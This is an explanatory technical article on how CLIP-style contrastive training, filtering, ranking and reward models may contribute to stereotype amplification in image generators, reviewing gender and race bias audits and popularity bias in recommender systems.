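# Popularity bias and stereotype amplification in contrastively trained image generators

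## What contrastive training is and where it enters image generation

Contrastive training teaches neural networks which things belong together. The networks receive true pairs mixed with false ones and adjust until they can pick out the true ones. The best-known model trained this way is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Text-to-image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions called *prompts*, came to rely on that score at several stages, from choosing training pictures to choosing among finished ones.

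Researchers often criticize these generators for producing pictures that look alike and for showing people in stereotypical roles. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) covers 36 papers on bias in such models, 32 of them concerned with gender. One suspicion is that CLIP contributes, because a model that rewards the best match between picture and words might reward the most typical picture. A request for a nurse would then return the most typical-looking nurse. This is plausible, but it combines several claims, and assessing them requires first understanding what CLIP does.

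### How CLIP learns to match

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million web images paired with their accompanying text. They found the pairs by searching for 500,000 words and phrases and took at most 20,000 pairs for each. The average was 800 pairs per query, far below the cap, so the cap reduced the number of pairs for the most common subjects but did not add any for rare ones.

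A batch might contain four photographs, each paired with its own caption: a nurse, captioned "a nurse checking a chart", a bicycle, a bowl of noodles and a lighthouse. An image encoder network turns each photograph into a long list of numbers, called a vector or *embedding*, and a text encoder does the same for each caption. CLIP then scales every vector to length 1, so that only its direction counts, and compares each photograph with each caption. Four of the sixteen comparisons are between a photograph and its own caption.

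The comparison uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, as its *similarity score*. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose the nurse photograph scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10, 0.12 and 0.08 with the other three. CLIP multiplies these scores by a scale factor, about 14 at the start of training, then converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each result and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The right caption gets about 85%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so each update turns the photograph's vector toward its own caption's vector and away from the others. CLIP also does this calculation for each caption against the four photographs and averages the two losses. Researchers call this loss InfoNCE. CLIP learns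 the scale factor too, up to a limit of 100. At 100, the same four scores would give the right caption practically all the probability, so small gaps between raw scores can mean large differences in fit.

Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which means more than a billion comparisons per batch.

This procedure uses no labels that mark a picture as showing a nurse or a woman. An image's vector can encode anything in the photograph that helps to pick out its caption, whether or not the caption mentions it. If most photographs with "nurse" in the caption show women, a woman's face becomes a useful clue. But a photograph has to fit its caption better than it fits the rest of the batch, so a picture that goes equally well with everything does not score higher for being common. In the ideal case, the score follows pointwise mutual information rather than popularity. Pointwise mutual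 information is the logarithm of how much more often an image and a text occur together than they would by chance.

### From noise to image

Most current generators are diffusion models or closely related flow-matching models. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. In training, developers blend a real picture x₀ with random noise ε in some proportion t, giving xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε. Given the blend, t and the prompt, the network learns to predict ε − x₀, the direction from the picture to the noise. To make a new image, the generator starts from pure noise at t = 1 and follows its own predictions backward in small steps to t = 0. It usually works on a compressed version of the image, which a separate network expands at the end. The prompt conditions every step, so the same noise can become a lighthouse or a bowl of noodles, depending on the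 prompt. Different noise under the same prompt also gives different pictures, so a generator has a distribution of images for each prompt. Bias is a property of that distribution and can't be seen in a single picture. A short prompt such as "a nurse" doesn't specify sex, age or camera angle, so the generator has to fill them in.

### Five points of entry

Developers can use a similarity model to filter a generator's training data, encode the prompt, steer the steps from noise to image, rank finished images, or supply the reward in further training.

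Contrastive models remain most firmly established in data filtering. Much of the text beside pictures on the web is unrelated to them, so developers score each pair and discard those with low scores. OpenAI's CLIP was used to filter the two billion pairs of the public dataset LAION-2B, according to *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023), so any model trained on them learns from pairs that CLIP scored as good matches. Alibaba's Qwen team ran web captions through two such filters, Chinese CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2, for the generator in its *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025). Another Alibaba team, in *Z-Image* (2025), also discarded pairs with low Chinese CLIP scores. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) lists a CLIP filter among the eight filters of the first training stage, and the next stage builds on the data that passed them. The embeddings from contrastive models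 can also help correct a skew in the data. The Z-Image team uses them to find concepts that are underrepresented in its data, then adds pictures of those concepts.

CLIP's use as a prompt encoder has declined far more. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its successor SDXL both relied on CLIP's text encoder (*oboro*, 2025), which handled syntax and spatial relations poorly. The encoder is also small. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) compares a CLIP encoder with 354 million parameters to the text model T5-XXL, with 4.7 billion, and to language models with 7 to 9 billion.

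Recent generators have mostly switched to language models, or to vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text:

| Generator | Prompt encoder |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Image (2025) | Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model |
| Z-Image (2025) | Qwen3-4B, a language model |
| FLUX.2 (2025) | Mistral-3, a vision-language model |
| Lens (2026) | GPT-OSS, a language model |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 (2026) | Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model |
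| Ideogram 4 (2026) | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a vision-language model |

The details for FLUX.2 come from Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025), and those for Ideogram 4 come from AMD, its hardware supplier. *Lens* (2026) uses a strong language model because it made the generator follow prompts more closely, learn faster and accept languages absent from its image captions. These encoders also learned from human text and pictures and may well link jobs with sexes, but if such a generator draws only female nurses, CLIP's text encoder cannot be the cause.

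Steering means changing the direction of each step as the image forms. A developer can steer with a similarity model by calculating which small change to the unfinished picture would raise its score, then pushing the picture that way. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) lists this as one way to use a scoring model without changing the generator's weights. A more common method, classifier-free guidance, does not need CLIP. The generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference by an amount called the guidance scale. Xu and colleagues use this method when their model produces images for further training, and Black Forest Labs lets developers set the scale themselves in one version of FLUX.2. Comparing predictions with and without the prompt resembles the comparison in contrastive training, but if guidance narrows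 the range of images, that is not evidence that CLIP caused the narrowing.

Ranking is the simplest of the five. In best-of-N selection, the developer generates N images for a prompt, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. The generator does not change, so anyone can add this step to any system, and a description of the model's architecture does not show whether it was used.

The last place contrastive training enters is the reward. After ordinary training, developers have the generator make a group of images for one prompt, a *reward model* scores each, and further training makes the above-average images more likely. The *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) says that ByteDance's Seedream 2.0 used CLIP as the reward model and that Seedream 3.0 replaced it with vision-language models, scaled from 1 billion to more than 20 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues also fine-tune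 vision-language models as reward models.

Reward models based on CLIP are still used at this stage, though. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2 against PickScore, a CLIP model fine-tuned on people's choices between images. They also tried their own reward model, built on a vision-language model and about 5 million human votes. With either one as the only reward, the score kept rising while image quality leveled off and then fell. The problem there comes from optimizing hard for any single score, contrastive or not. The newer reward models also favor certain looks. One of Xu and colleagues' rewards grades portraits partly on facial attractiveness, which seems to push toward uniform faces at least as directly as a CLIP score does.

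All of this concerns generators whose makers publish the details. Ban and colleagues give leaderboard figures from September 2026, based on blind votes between pairs of images, in which closed models from Google and ByteDance ranked above the best open one. The Z-Image team describes the leading commercial systems as "black boxes". According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone. If one in a hundred of those images showed a person at work, a shift of one percentage point in who does which job would change 400,000 images a week.

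### Common, stereotyped, or merely alike

Generated images can have several faults, which need separate names because they can occur separately. A *base rate* is the share of a group or type of image in a stated reference population, such as the training data or the workforce. *Popularity bias* is a system's tendency to output already common items more often than the reference data or users' tastes warrant. The term comes from research on recommender systems, which are programs that suggest items such as films or products. An image is *stereotype-consistent* when an attribute the prompt doesn't specify, such as gender, is the one usually associated with the prompt. *Stereotype amplification* occurs when the share of such images exceeds a stated base rate. *Homogenization* is a loss of variety across outputs, users or successive generations of models.

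Suppose 80 of every 100 training pictures of nurses show women, and 40 of every 100 are head-and-shoulders portraits, the most common format. If a generator prompted with "a nurse" produces 80 women and 20 men, all in head-and-shoulders portraits, its output is homogenized and shows popularity bias toward that format, but it has not amplified the gender stereotype. A generator can also amplify a stereotype while its output becomes more varied. If women appear in 30% of the training pictures of people cooking dinner and in 50% of the generated ones, the share that fits the stereotype has risen, but the mix of men and women is more even.

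Ban and colleagues found that their training pushed the generator toward photorealism even when the prompt asked for a cartoon, a narrowing unrelated to social stereotypes.

Whether a generator appears to amplify a stereotype can depend on the reference population. If 90% of working nurses were women, the imaginary generator above would match its training data but still underrepresent women relative to the workforce. Wan and colleagues cite a finding that Stable Diffusion gave dark skin to more than 80% of the "inmates" it drew, while people of color make up less than half of the US prison population. The gap is large, but the two percentages are not quite comparable, because one is based on skin tone in pictures and the other on a demographic category. Among the studies they review, one estimates amplification against the training data and another against real-world statistics. Comparing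 against the training data requires counting the people in it. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) does this for one large web dataset, using automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race or ethnicity of nearly 200 million human figures.

With these terms, the suspicion about CLIP can be tested by asking whether a given step raises the share of the most common images, or of the stereotype-consistent ones, above a named base rate. If p is the base rate, q₀ the share without the step and q₁ the share with it, the step's effect is q₁ − q₀, and there is amplification if q₁ is greater than p. A test needs both comparisons. For example, a ranking step could raise the share of women among generated nurses from 60% to 70% when their share in the training data is 80%. This moves the output toward the stereotype but leaves it below the base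 rate. A generator's output could also be far above the base rate without the ranking step adding anything.

Small effects can also accumulate along the pipeline. In the same example, where 80% of the nurses pictured are women, the odds start at 4 to 1. A filter that keeps pictures of female nurses 1.2 times as often as those of male nurses raises the odds to 4.8 to 1. If the generator reproduces the filtered data faithfully, and a ranking step then favors women by a factor of 1.5, the odds reach 7.2 to 1, or about 88% women. An audit of the finished images would show the eight-point increase but not which steps caused it.

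## How stereotype amplification is measured

Researchers have measured amplification in image generators against four base rates: all the training images on a subject, only the training images whose captions resemble the prompt, labor statistics, and equal shares for each group.

### Four base rates for the same pictures

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compare generated images with training images using a short formula. For a given occupation, G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage of women in the training images. Amplification is

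A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

A is the generated images' distance from an even gender split minus the training images' distance, so it is positive when the generated images are more lopsided. In the paper's opening example, women appear in 25% of the training images whose captions contain "engineer" and in 10% of the generated ones, so A is 40 − 25 = 15 points. But many of those captions also contain a gender word or a first name, and a prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" contains neither. Among the training images with "engineer" captions that lack such clues, women appear in 10%, so A is 40 − 40 = 0.

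Other reference populations can replace T in the formula. The audit in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) uses US labor statistics, in which women make up 16% of engineers.

| Base rate for engineers | Women in the base rate | Amplification when the output shows 10% women |
|---|---|---|
| All training images with "engineer" in the caption | 25% | 15 points |
| Training images with no gender clue in the caption | 10% | 0 points |
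| US workforce | 16% | 6 points |
| Equal shares | 50% | 40 points |

The 25% and 10% are round numbers for illustration. In the full results, Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 generator, drew women in at most 2.6% of its engineer pictures with any of the prompts. That is at least 7 points of amplification even against the 10% base rate.

Whether a model appears to amplify a stereotype can depend on whether its pictures are compared with its training images or with the workforce. With the prompt "a portrait photo of a librarian", 83.6% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures showed women, which is 9 points more than in the training images (74.4%) but almost the same as among US librarians (84%). With "a photo of a CEO at work", 18.5% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures showed women, which is slightly more than in its training images (15%) but far less than among American chief executives (31%).

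The formula measures how uneven the gender split is, regardless of which way the stereotype points. In the earlier example of people cooking dinner, women's share rises from 30% to 50%, so A is −20 points even though the stereotype-consistent share has gone up. Seshadri and colleagues also exclude any occupation whose majority gender flips between training and output. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, nine of their 62 occupations flipped under every prompt. The average therefore omits supervisors, the occupation with the largest shift in the study, where women make up 65% of the training images and between 5% and 18% of the generated ones. Some flips go the other way, as with authors, who are 43% women in the training images and 53% to 84% women in the generated ones.

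### How much the captions explain

Generators are trained to reproduce their data, so it is odd that they would exaggerate it. To investigate, Seshadri and colleagues wrote four prompts for each of the 62 occupations, none of which mentioned gender. The prompts asked for a photo of the person's face, a portrait photo, a photo of the person smiling, and a photo of the person at work. They generated 500 images per occupation and prompt, or 124,000 for each of two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, at the default guidance scale of 7.5. Both generators were trained on the English portion of LAION, a public web dataset. For the base rate, the researchers searched LAION's captions for each occupation and took a random sample of 500 images. They then used CLIP to label the people in both sets of images as women or men.

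Against the random sample, Stable Diffusion 1.4 amplified by 12.57 points on average. The team then changed which training images counted.

Captions with gender words, pronouns or gendered first names made up 59.5% of the total and were dropped first. People who write captions seem to mention gender more often when it is unexpected: 68% of the captions for female mechanics contained a gender clue, against 30% for male mechanics. Dropping these captions lowers the base rate for women among mechanics in the training sample from 17.6% to about 9%, so few of the training images captioned just "mechanic" show women. With the gendered captions removed, average amplification fell to 8.66 points.

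Captions differ from prompts in other ways too. Captions with the word "president" covered the heads of companies, charities and a basketball club, while the prompt produced mostly heads of state, often American ones. The team therefore picked the 500 captions closest to each prompt, using a text-embedding model other than CLIP's to avoid importing CLIP's own associations. This adjustment alone brought amplification to 6.76 points, and both together brought it to 4.35.

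| Training images used as the base rate | Average of four prompts | "Face" prompt | "Portrait" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| No gender clue in the caption | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Caption closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Both adjustments | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

These figures, in points, are for Stable Diffusion 1.4; those for 1.5 are similar, ending at 3.59 on average.

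A final experiment removed the mismatch by using the original training captions as prompts. The team generated 10 images for each caption and found average amplification of only 0.68 points. The average was low partly because many captions specify a man or a woman, and the generator followed them 98% of the time. Among captions without gender clues, amplification was 2.05 points. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased the captions, amplification was 0.69 points overall and 2.49 without gender clues, so the generator had not simply memorized its captions.

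The remaining amplification is small, but 0.68 and 2.05 both differ significantly from zero, as do the matched results for the portrait and at-work prompts. Seshadri and colleagues treat 0.68 as a lower bound. Training captions often describe clothes, actions and surroundings, which leave the generator less to fill in. A prompt like "a nurse" is closer to the short prompts, so 4.35 points, with a range of about 1 to 9 depending on wording, seems the better estimate for it.

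The study can't show how much of the remainder comes from CLIP. Both generators encode prompts with CLIP's text encoder, which was trained on data that OpenAI has not released. The authors note that comparing training images with outputs cannot separate the encoder's effect from the effects of everything else between the images and the outputs. These effects could also partly cancel, so each could be large even if their total is small.

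LAION used CLIP to filter its image-text pairs before any generator was trained on them, so the base rate T includes any skew the filter introduced. If the filter favored stereotypical pictures, it would have made T more skewed and the measured amplification A smaller. Detecting this would require comparing the web pairs before and after filtering.

### Pictures against the workforce

An early audit, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022), generated 100 faces for each of ten occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared them with US labor statistics for 2021. By the paper's labels, 99% of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56% in the workforce. All the generated flight attendants were women, although women hold only a slight majority of those jobs in the statistics.

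Comparing generated images with the actual makeup of American occupations shows whether the images exaggerate real disparities, but not whether the generator distorted what it learned. If 99% of the web photographs captioned "software developer" showed white people, a generator that reproduced that proportion would show white people in 99% of its images of software developers. The effect on viewers is the same either way, but finding the step that causes the skew also requires examining the training images.

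Comparing generated images with workforce data can also show when a generator reverses a real difference between occupations instead of exaggerating it. In the US, a larger share of cooks than chefs are white, but the generator drew most cooks as non-white and most chefs as white. Bianchi and colleagues link this reversal to prestige, since chefs earn almost twice as much as cooks.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) studied more than jobs in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They wrote 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about everyday activities, places, objects and occupations, and generated 200 images per prompt with each of five open generators from the Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 families. They removed images that showed no person of recognizable gender or showed both men and women, which left about 2.3 million. Women appeared in about 88% of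 the baby-care images and 3% of the lawn-mowing images.

Those numbers fit familiar stereotypes, but Girrbach and colleagues could check whether they exceed a base rate only for occupations, because no labor statistics cover mowing the lawn or looking after a baby at home. They suspect amplification in those activities too. For the 365 occupations with US figures, they counted how often the generators increased the majority gender's share. Depending on the generator, the male majority grew in 79% to 88% of male-majority jobs, and the female majority grew in 41% to 63% of female-majority jobs. If the generators only amplified stereotypes, both ranges should be high. The difference suggests that the generators also default toward men, which adds to the stereotype in male-majority jobs and works against it in female-majority ones.

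Gupta and Brown found a stronger form of the same default. They audited 20 occupations across four generations of Stable Diffusion, with 100 images per occupation and model. Women's share of the images was lower than their share of the workforce by an average of 27 percentage points in version 1.5, 31 in SDXL and 20 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But much of that gap came from jobs held mostly by women. Women made up 31% of the hair stylists SDXL drew, against 92% in the workforce, which underrepresents women but is the opposite of stereotype amplification. The average gap in women's share therefore combines underrepresentation that amplifies stereotypes with underrepresentation that goes against them.

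Comparing generated images with labor statistics requires deciding which job a prompt refers to. For "cleaner", Gupta and Brown could choose the figure for janitors (29% women), the figure for maids and housekeepers (89%), or a weighted average (46%), which they used. The people their generators drew were 8% to 20% women, below all three figures. A generator that drew 30% women would have nearly matched the figure for janitors but fallen 59 points below the one for maids and housekeepers. "Scientist" is similarly ambiguous, since women are about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists.

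### Commercial generators, objects and faces

Developers of closed commercial generators do not publish their training images, so outside auditors need another base rate. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney was given only the names of 67 occupations and drew a woman for 11 of them. Workforce shares are published for eight of those 11, and in seven of the eight, women's share is above their 47.1% share of all employed people. The dataset counts a picture as stereotype-congruent when the gender shown matches the majority in that job. This measure shows whether the images follow the stereotype but not whether they amplify it, because a picture of a woman counts the same for a job that is 55% female as for one that is 95% female.

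Gupta and Brown tested OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on the five most stereotyped jobs in their study. A little over two thirds of the people in its images were men, compared with 84.5% for the open generators. The test used a single prompt and 20 images per job, so it is only weak evidence that the commercial model was less skewed.

The largest recent audit of commercial systems, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026), measured attractiveness. It used 51,300 faces from 27 generators, including GPT Image 2, Midjourney v8 and Google's Nano Banana models. The prompts named a race or nationality, a sex and an occupation, but never mentioned attractiveness. The baseline was 89,435 photographs of real people. In a smaller sample, 550 American adults rated the faces from all 23 generators with enough images as more attractive than the photographs, by 0.34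 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale. A gender count would miss a narrowing toward attractive faces, because it can happen without any change in who holds which job.

It is unclear what base rate an audit of objects should use. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked five generators, including GPT Image-1 and Google's Imagen 4, for eight kinds of product "for women", "for men" and for seven other groups. They generated 20 images for each combination. In 26.6% of the combinations, all 20 images shared the same attribute value, such as rose gold for laptops meant for women. The researchers accept that real preferences may differ between groups and object only to exaggeration beyond those differences, but have no data on the preferences.

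Complete uniformity still puts a rough lower bound on the generator's true rate for an attribute, because a rate below about 86% would produce 20 matches in a row less than 5% of the time. Few real groups of customers agree that closely on a color, so amplification is likely in many of these cases, although nobody has measured its size. When the prompt didn't name a group, the products looked most like those generated for middle-aged and white people.

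*Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) evaluates 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. The researchers generated three pictures for each of 100 random objects and scored how unevenly unrequested things appeared in them, how far the contents differed from the prompt, and how often a classifier failed to find the requested object. General-purpose models improved over time by these scores, while models tuned for art and anime got worse. None of the scores counts men and women or uses a base rate, so the improvement is little evidence of a change in stereotyping, although popular summaries could easily present it as a fall in "bias".

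### Errors in the labels

Labeling millions of faces by hand is impractical, so audits rely on models, often CLIP itself. Seshadri and colleagues used CLIP to compare each face with the texts "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man" and kept only images with a single face and a probability of at least 90% for one of the texts. Seven people then labeled 200 of the images, and CLIP agreed with their majority 98% of the time. Bianchi and colleagues averaged the CLIP vectors of photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender, then gave each generated face the label of the nearest average. The only race labels were white, Black and Asian, so a face that fit none of them was still given one.

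CLIP was also the generator's text encoder in both studies, so the generator could produce what CLIP associates with a word, and CLIP could then classify the image by the same association. The human check makes this unlikely to matter much for gender. Race is harder to judge from a face, so a figure such as 99% white deserves more caution.

How much a labeling error matters depends on the base rate. Suppose a labeler mistakes one woman in ten for a man and never makes the opposite mistake. If a generator draws nurses as 90% women, the same share as in a hypothetical workforce, the labeler counts only 81% as women, and the audit finds a false 9-point gap. If the researcher instead compares the output with training images that are also 90% women, and labels both with the same tool, both measure 81% and the gap disappears. This works only if the labeler errs equally often on photographs and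 generated images. Alvero and colleagues applied the same logic to race. One of their automated measures scored white faces above Black ones by 0.23 standard deviations in real photographs and by 0.61 in generated images, so a fixed bias in the measure could not account for the whole gap.

Labeling errors are worse when they depend on a person's surroundings. If a labeler takes a hard hat as evidence of a man, it will label female engineers as men, and the measurement will show a stereotype that the pictures do not contain. Girrbach and colleagues reduced this risk by cropping each picture to the individual person before a vision-language model labeled them. The model matched the human labels on 228 of 229 photographs. Even so, some images have no clear answer. *Strike a POSE* (2026), an audit of four open generators, used a second model to describe pictures generated from prompts that explicitly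 asked for women, and 13% of the pictures were visually ambiguous to that model.

Two of the audits disagree sharply about how often Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws women as teachers. Seshadri and colleagues found women in 58% to 87% of images, depending on the prompt, while Gupta and Brown found at most 24%. Their prompts differ somewhat, and Seshadri and colleagues discarded unclear images, but the gap of at least 34 points is larger than most of the amplification either study reports. The labels are the most likely cause. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a face-analysis program built mainly on real photographs, with a setting that returns a label even when it finds no face. One of them checked 50 images and agreed with 48 of the labels, a smaller check than Seshadri and colleagues', which used seven people and 200 images. Girrbach and colleagues' results support a weaker version of Gupta and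 Brown's finding that generators draw mostly men in female-majority jobs, but the size of the effect is uncertain until someone relabels both sets of images with one tool.

Automatic measures can also get a trend wrong. By Alvero and colleagues' automated measures, Midjourney's images exceeded photographs in attractiveness by 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 and 0.36 in version 8, but by human ratings the gap grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) likewise found only a partial correlation between established metrics and people's ratings of images from five generators.

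### Errors from the wording

Changing a few words of the prompt can change the result more than changing the generator. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew women in 9.4% of its images for "a portrait photo of an attorney" and in 65.1% for "a photo of an attorney at work". With 500 images per prompt, chance accounts for only a couple of percentage points of that difference. An audit using only one of these prompts would have found either an extreme male skew or a female majority, depending on the prompt.

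Most of these studies average over several prompts to reduce the influence of any one prompt, but the average still depends on which prompts the researchers wrote. Girrbach and colleagues varied only the opening words, such as "a person", "someone" or "a colleague", and found small effects that largely balanced out. The description of the scene seems to matter more than the word for the person.

Measuring how sensitive a model is to prompt wording takes many images. Gupta and Brown report that the spread in men's share across their five prompts grew from 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and conclude that newer models are more sensitive. But they generated only 20 images per prompt for each job. With so few, chance alone produces a spread of about 11 points when the true share is 50%, and less when it is close to 0% or 100%. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium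 produced a more even mix of men and women in many jobs, so its spread would have grown somewhat even if wording had no effect.

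## Popularity bias and feedback loops in recommender systems

The audits show that generators sometimes exaggerate the biases in their training data, but they don't explain why. Researchers have studied the same problem for longer in recommender systems, where they can often count every item in the training data and companies can randomly assign millions of people to different versions of a system. Many recommenders also score items much as CLIP scores images, by comparing vectors.

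### From clicks to a ranked list

The most common recommender design in online retail is collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the choices of people with similar histories. The developer builds a table with one row per user and one column per item, and marks each cell where the user clicked on, bought or rated the item. Most cells are empty. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) uses the film dataset MovieLens 1M, in which 6,040 people gave 1,000,209 ratings to 3,706 films, filling about 4.5% of the cells.

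An embedding model fills in the remaining cells. It gives each user and each item a vector and scores each pair by the dot product, which is the sum of the two vectors' entry-by-entry products. Unlike cosine similarity, the dot product grows with the length of the vectors, so an item with a long vector can score well with many users. Training raises the scores of the marked cells and lowers the others. The system then ranks the items a user hasn't chosen by score and shows the top few.

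Ranking items and showing only the top ones can make skewed data more skewed, even if every prediction is right. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between 100 users, of whom 30 would pick film A, 25 would pick film B, and the rest would pick among many other films. If the system can show each user only one film, its best choice is always A, so A gets 100% of the recommendations even though only 30% of the users would pick it.

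Recommenders trained on real data also amplify popularity bias. *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic embedding model trained on data from Douban, a Chinese review site. The most popular 20% of items received 86.3% of the interactions in the data but more than 99.7% of the model's recommendation slots. Their share relative to all other items therefore rose from about 6 to 1 in the data to more than 330 to 1 in the recommendations. The top 0.6% of items received more than 63% of the slots.

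Some skew in recommendations is warranted because some films appeal to more people. Popularity bias is the skew beyond what the data or people's tastes justify, and these two standards can differ. Clicks reflect taste, but they also reflect which items the platform stocked, where they appeared on the page and what an earlier recommender suggested. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022), a field experiment on the MovieLens site, found that recommending a film increased viewing by more than exposure alone did. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) modeled viewers' choices at Netflix to separate the value of a recommendation from the value of the title. Without such a correction, comparing recommendations with past clicks can understate the bias, just as comparing generated images with LAION's images leaves out any skew that CLIP's filter had already added.

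The excess can do harm by reinforcing inequalities, including the underrepresentation of female artists (*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, 2026). But popularity also carries information about quality, and *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that a loop that amplifies popularity can bring a good item to more people.

### Popularity as the largest part of the scores

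Sorting explains part of the excess. Lin and colleagues found another part in the scores themselves. Imagine a table of every user's predicted score for every item. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits this table into a sum of layers:

Ŷ = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

Ŷ is the table of scores. In each layer, p is a list of weights for the users, q is a list of weights for the items, and σ is the size of the layer. The layers are ordered from largest to smallest, so the first one contains the pattern that users share most.

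Lin and colleagues trained three kinds of model with three loss functions on three datasets. In every case, the cosine between q₁, the item weights in the first layer, and the number of interactions each item had was above 0.98. Popularity is therefore almost entirely in the first layer, and the later layers hold differences in taste.

A made-up example shows how this produces bias. Suppose the first layer gives a hit film 0.6 and an obscure horror film 0.2 for every user. For horror fans, the second layer subtracts 0.3 from the hit and adds 0.3 to the horror film. The totals are then 0.3 and 0.5, so the model recommends the horror film. If the model has learned only half of the second layer, the totals are 0.45 and 0.35, and it recommends the hit.

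Short vectors and limited training are two common conditions that have this effect. Short vectors save memory and limit overfitting, but a model with vectors of length d can hold at most d layers. Training keeps the largest ones, so information about users' tastes is lost first. On MovieLens, the share of popular items in the recommendation lists rose as Lin and colleagues shortened the vectors. Limited training has this effect because the first layer grows quickly and the others slowly. The bias was therefore worst early on, and many of the smaller layers were still far from their final size when training ended.

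The researchers also tested this mechanism by adding a penalty on the size of the first layer, and the share of popular items fell. As the penalty grew, accuracy rose and then declined, which suggests that the models had overweighted popularity but that some weight on it was useful.

Their theoretical guarantee is weaker than their measurements. They assume that popularity follows a power law, with the number of interactions for the item ranked g proportional to g^−α. If α is above 2, the cosine must be at least √((2 − ζ(α))/ζ(2α)), where ζ is the Riemann zeta function. At α = 3 this gives 0.89. But any α above 2 means that the top item has more than 60% of all interactions. In MovieLens 1M no film can have more than 0.6%, because there are a million ratings and each of the 6,040 users can rate a film only once. The paper gives a more general bound for flatter data, but the support for the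 0.98 figure comes mainly from the experiments.

### How much of the score is popularity?

Cheng (2026), in *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores*, derives the popularity part from the training objective. His recommender predicts the next item with a softmax, the same conversion of scores into probabilities that CLIP uses. If it learns perfectly, its score for item i in context c, such as a user's history, is

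score(c, i) = PMI(c, i) + log p(i) + a(c)

Here p(i) is the item's share of all interactions, and a(c) is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose a thriller gets 1% of all views and 4% of the views by a certain kind of user, and a documentary gets 0.1% and 2%. The documentary has the higher PMI, log 20 against log 4. But after adding log p(i), the thriller ranks first, with a score of log 0.04 against log 0.02.

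That ranking is correct if the goal is to predict the next view, so the popularity term alone doesn't cause amplification. Amplification starts when a model gives the term too much weight relative to PMI, as in Lin and colleagues' short-vector models, or when the system shows only the top of the list. The derivation holds for any network that encodes the context, so a better encoder does not remove the term.

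Cheng then analyzed 459,105 product views from the Chinese retailer Alibaba and found that the popularity component shared by all users made up only 1.9% of the variation in the scores, after subtracting each user's average score. The cosine between the first layer's item weights and the logarithm of popularity was 0.53, far below Lin and colleagues' 0.98.

The two results are compatible, because the calculations differ. Lin and colleagues used raw scores and raw popularity counts. Unless the averages are subtracted first, two lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine even if they rank items in opposite orders. For example, (10, 9, 8) and (8, 9, 10) have a cosine of 0.98. Real popularity counts are much more uneven, so a high cosine there does show agreement about the biggest hits, but it is weak evidence of agreement about the rest of the catalog. Views were also spread unusually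 evenly in Cheng's sample, where the top 1% of items received 5% of them. His figure shows that popularity can be a small part of the scores, though it may be a larger part on other platforms.

Cheng's model scaled its vectors to a fixed length, as CLIP does, but popularity still affected the scores. When he supplied log p separately during training, so that the vectors didn't have to encode it, the shared component shrank by 98.6%. He could then choose how much popularity to add back when ranking. The table shows the average share of a user's later views that appeared in that user's list of 50 items, and the share of the catalog that appeared in at least one user's list.

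| Weight on recent popularity | Later views found | Catalog shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.2% | 99.5% |
| 0.25 | 36.8% | 92.8% |
| 0.5 | 36.8% | 80.4% |
| 1 | 36.6% | 72.6% |

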